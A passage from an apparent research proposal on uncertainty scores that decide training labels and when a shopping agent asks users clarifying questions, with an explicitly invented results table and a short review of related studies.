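6. Repeat the test on messages of a new kind, such as requests about furniture. Run it once with the old thresholds and once with thresholds reset to ask about 10% of the new messages.

Resetting the thresholds keeps the number of questions the same for every score, so it shows which score ranks the unfamiliar messages best. Keeping the old thresholds shows what would happen if the shop didn't notice the change. An agent might then ask questions about half of the furniture messages or almost none of them, so the result has to include the burden of those questions.

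Here are invented results for two of the scores, given as wrong returns per 10,000 messages.

| Labels chosen by | Check-ins triggered by total uncertainty | Check-ins triggered by epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 600 | 900 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 500 | 850 |

The best shared score in the table is total uncertainty, with 600 wrong returns. Choosing labels by epistemic uncertainty and triggering check-ins by total uncertainty would reduce this to 500, so sharing a score loses $2,000 per 10,000 messages. The developer can choose the label score before choosing the trigger, because labeling by epistemic uncertainty saves 100 wrong returns with the total-uncertainty trigger and 50 with the other. If it had helped with one trigger and hurt with the other, the developer would have to choose the two scores together.

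Variation between training runs would be the main source of error. With 10,000 messages and an error rate of 5%, the test has a standard error of only 0.2 percentage points, but in earlier experiments two ways of choosing labels often differed by less than two runs of the same method did. Five starting points may therefore be too few. Adding runs takes much more compute than adding check-in scores, which requires no retraining.

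Several studies cover parts of this design. Paplhám and colleagues tested the same methods for choosing labels and for abstaining, but scored the two uses separately instead of measuring the final result of each combination. Sayin and colleagues measured the final value of a classifier that abstains and varied how they chose its labels, but always used its confidence to decide when to abstain. Hoque and colleagues removed one of their robot's two scores from both training and deployment at once, so their results can't show whether the score was needed for training, deployment, or both.

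Among studies of language-model agents, Matsnev's comes closest to testing when an agent should check in. He prompts a fixed model to output its confidence in the next action separately from its uncertainty about the request, and some of his test tasks are labeled by whether the request was incomplete. Separating the two signals improved the agents' requests for clarification. A crossed experiment would also have to vary how the model's training labels were chosen.

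*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) influences the questions an agent asks after release by rewarding it during training for questions whose answers shift its beliefs towards what the user wants. The developer knows the user's true goal in training, but the agent doesn't know it after release, so it can't calculate this reward to decide whether to ask.
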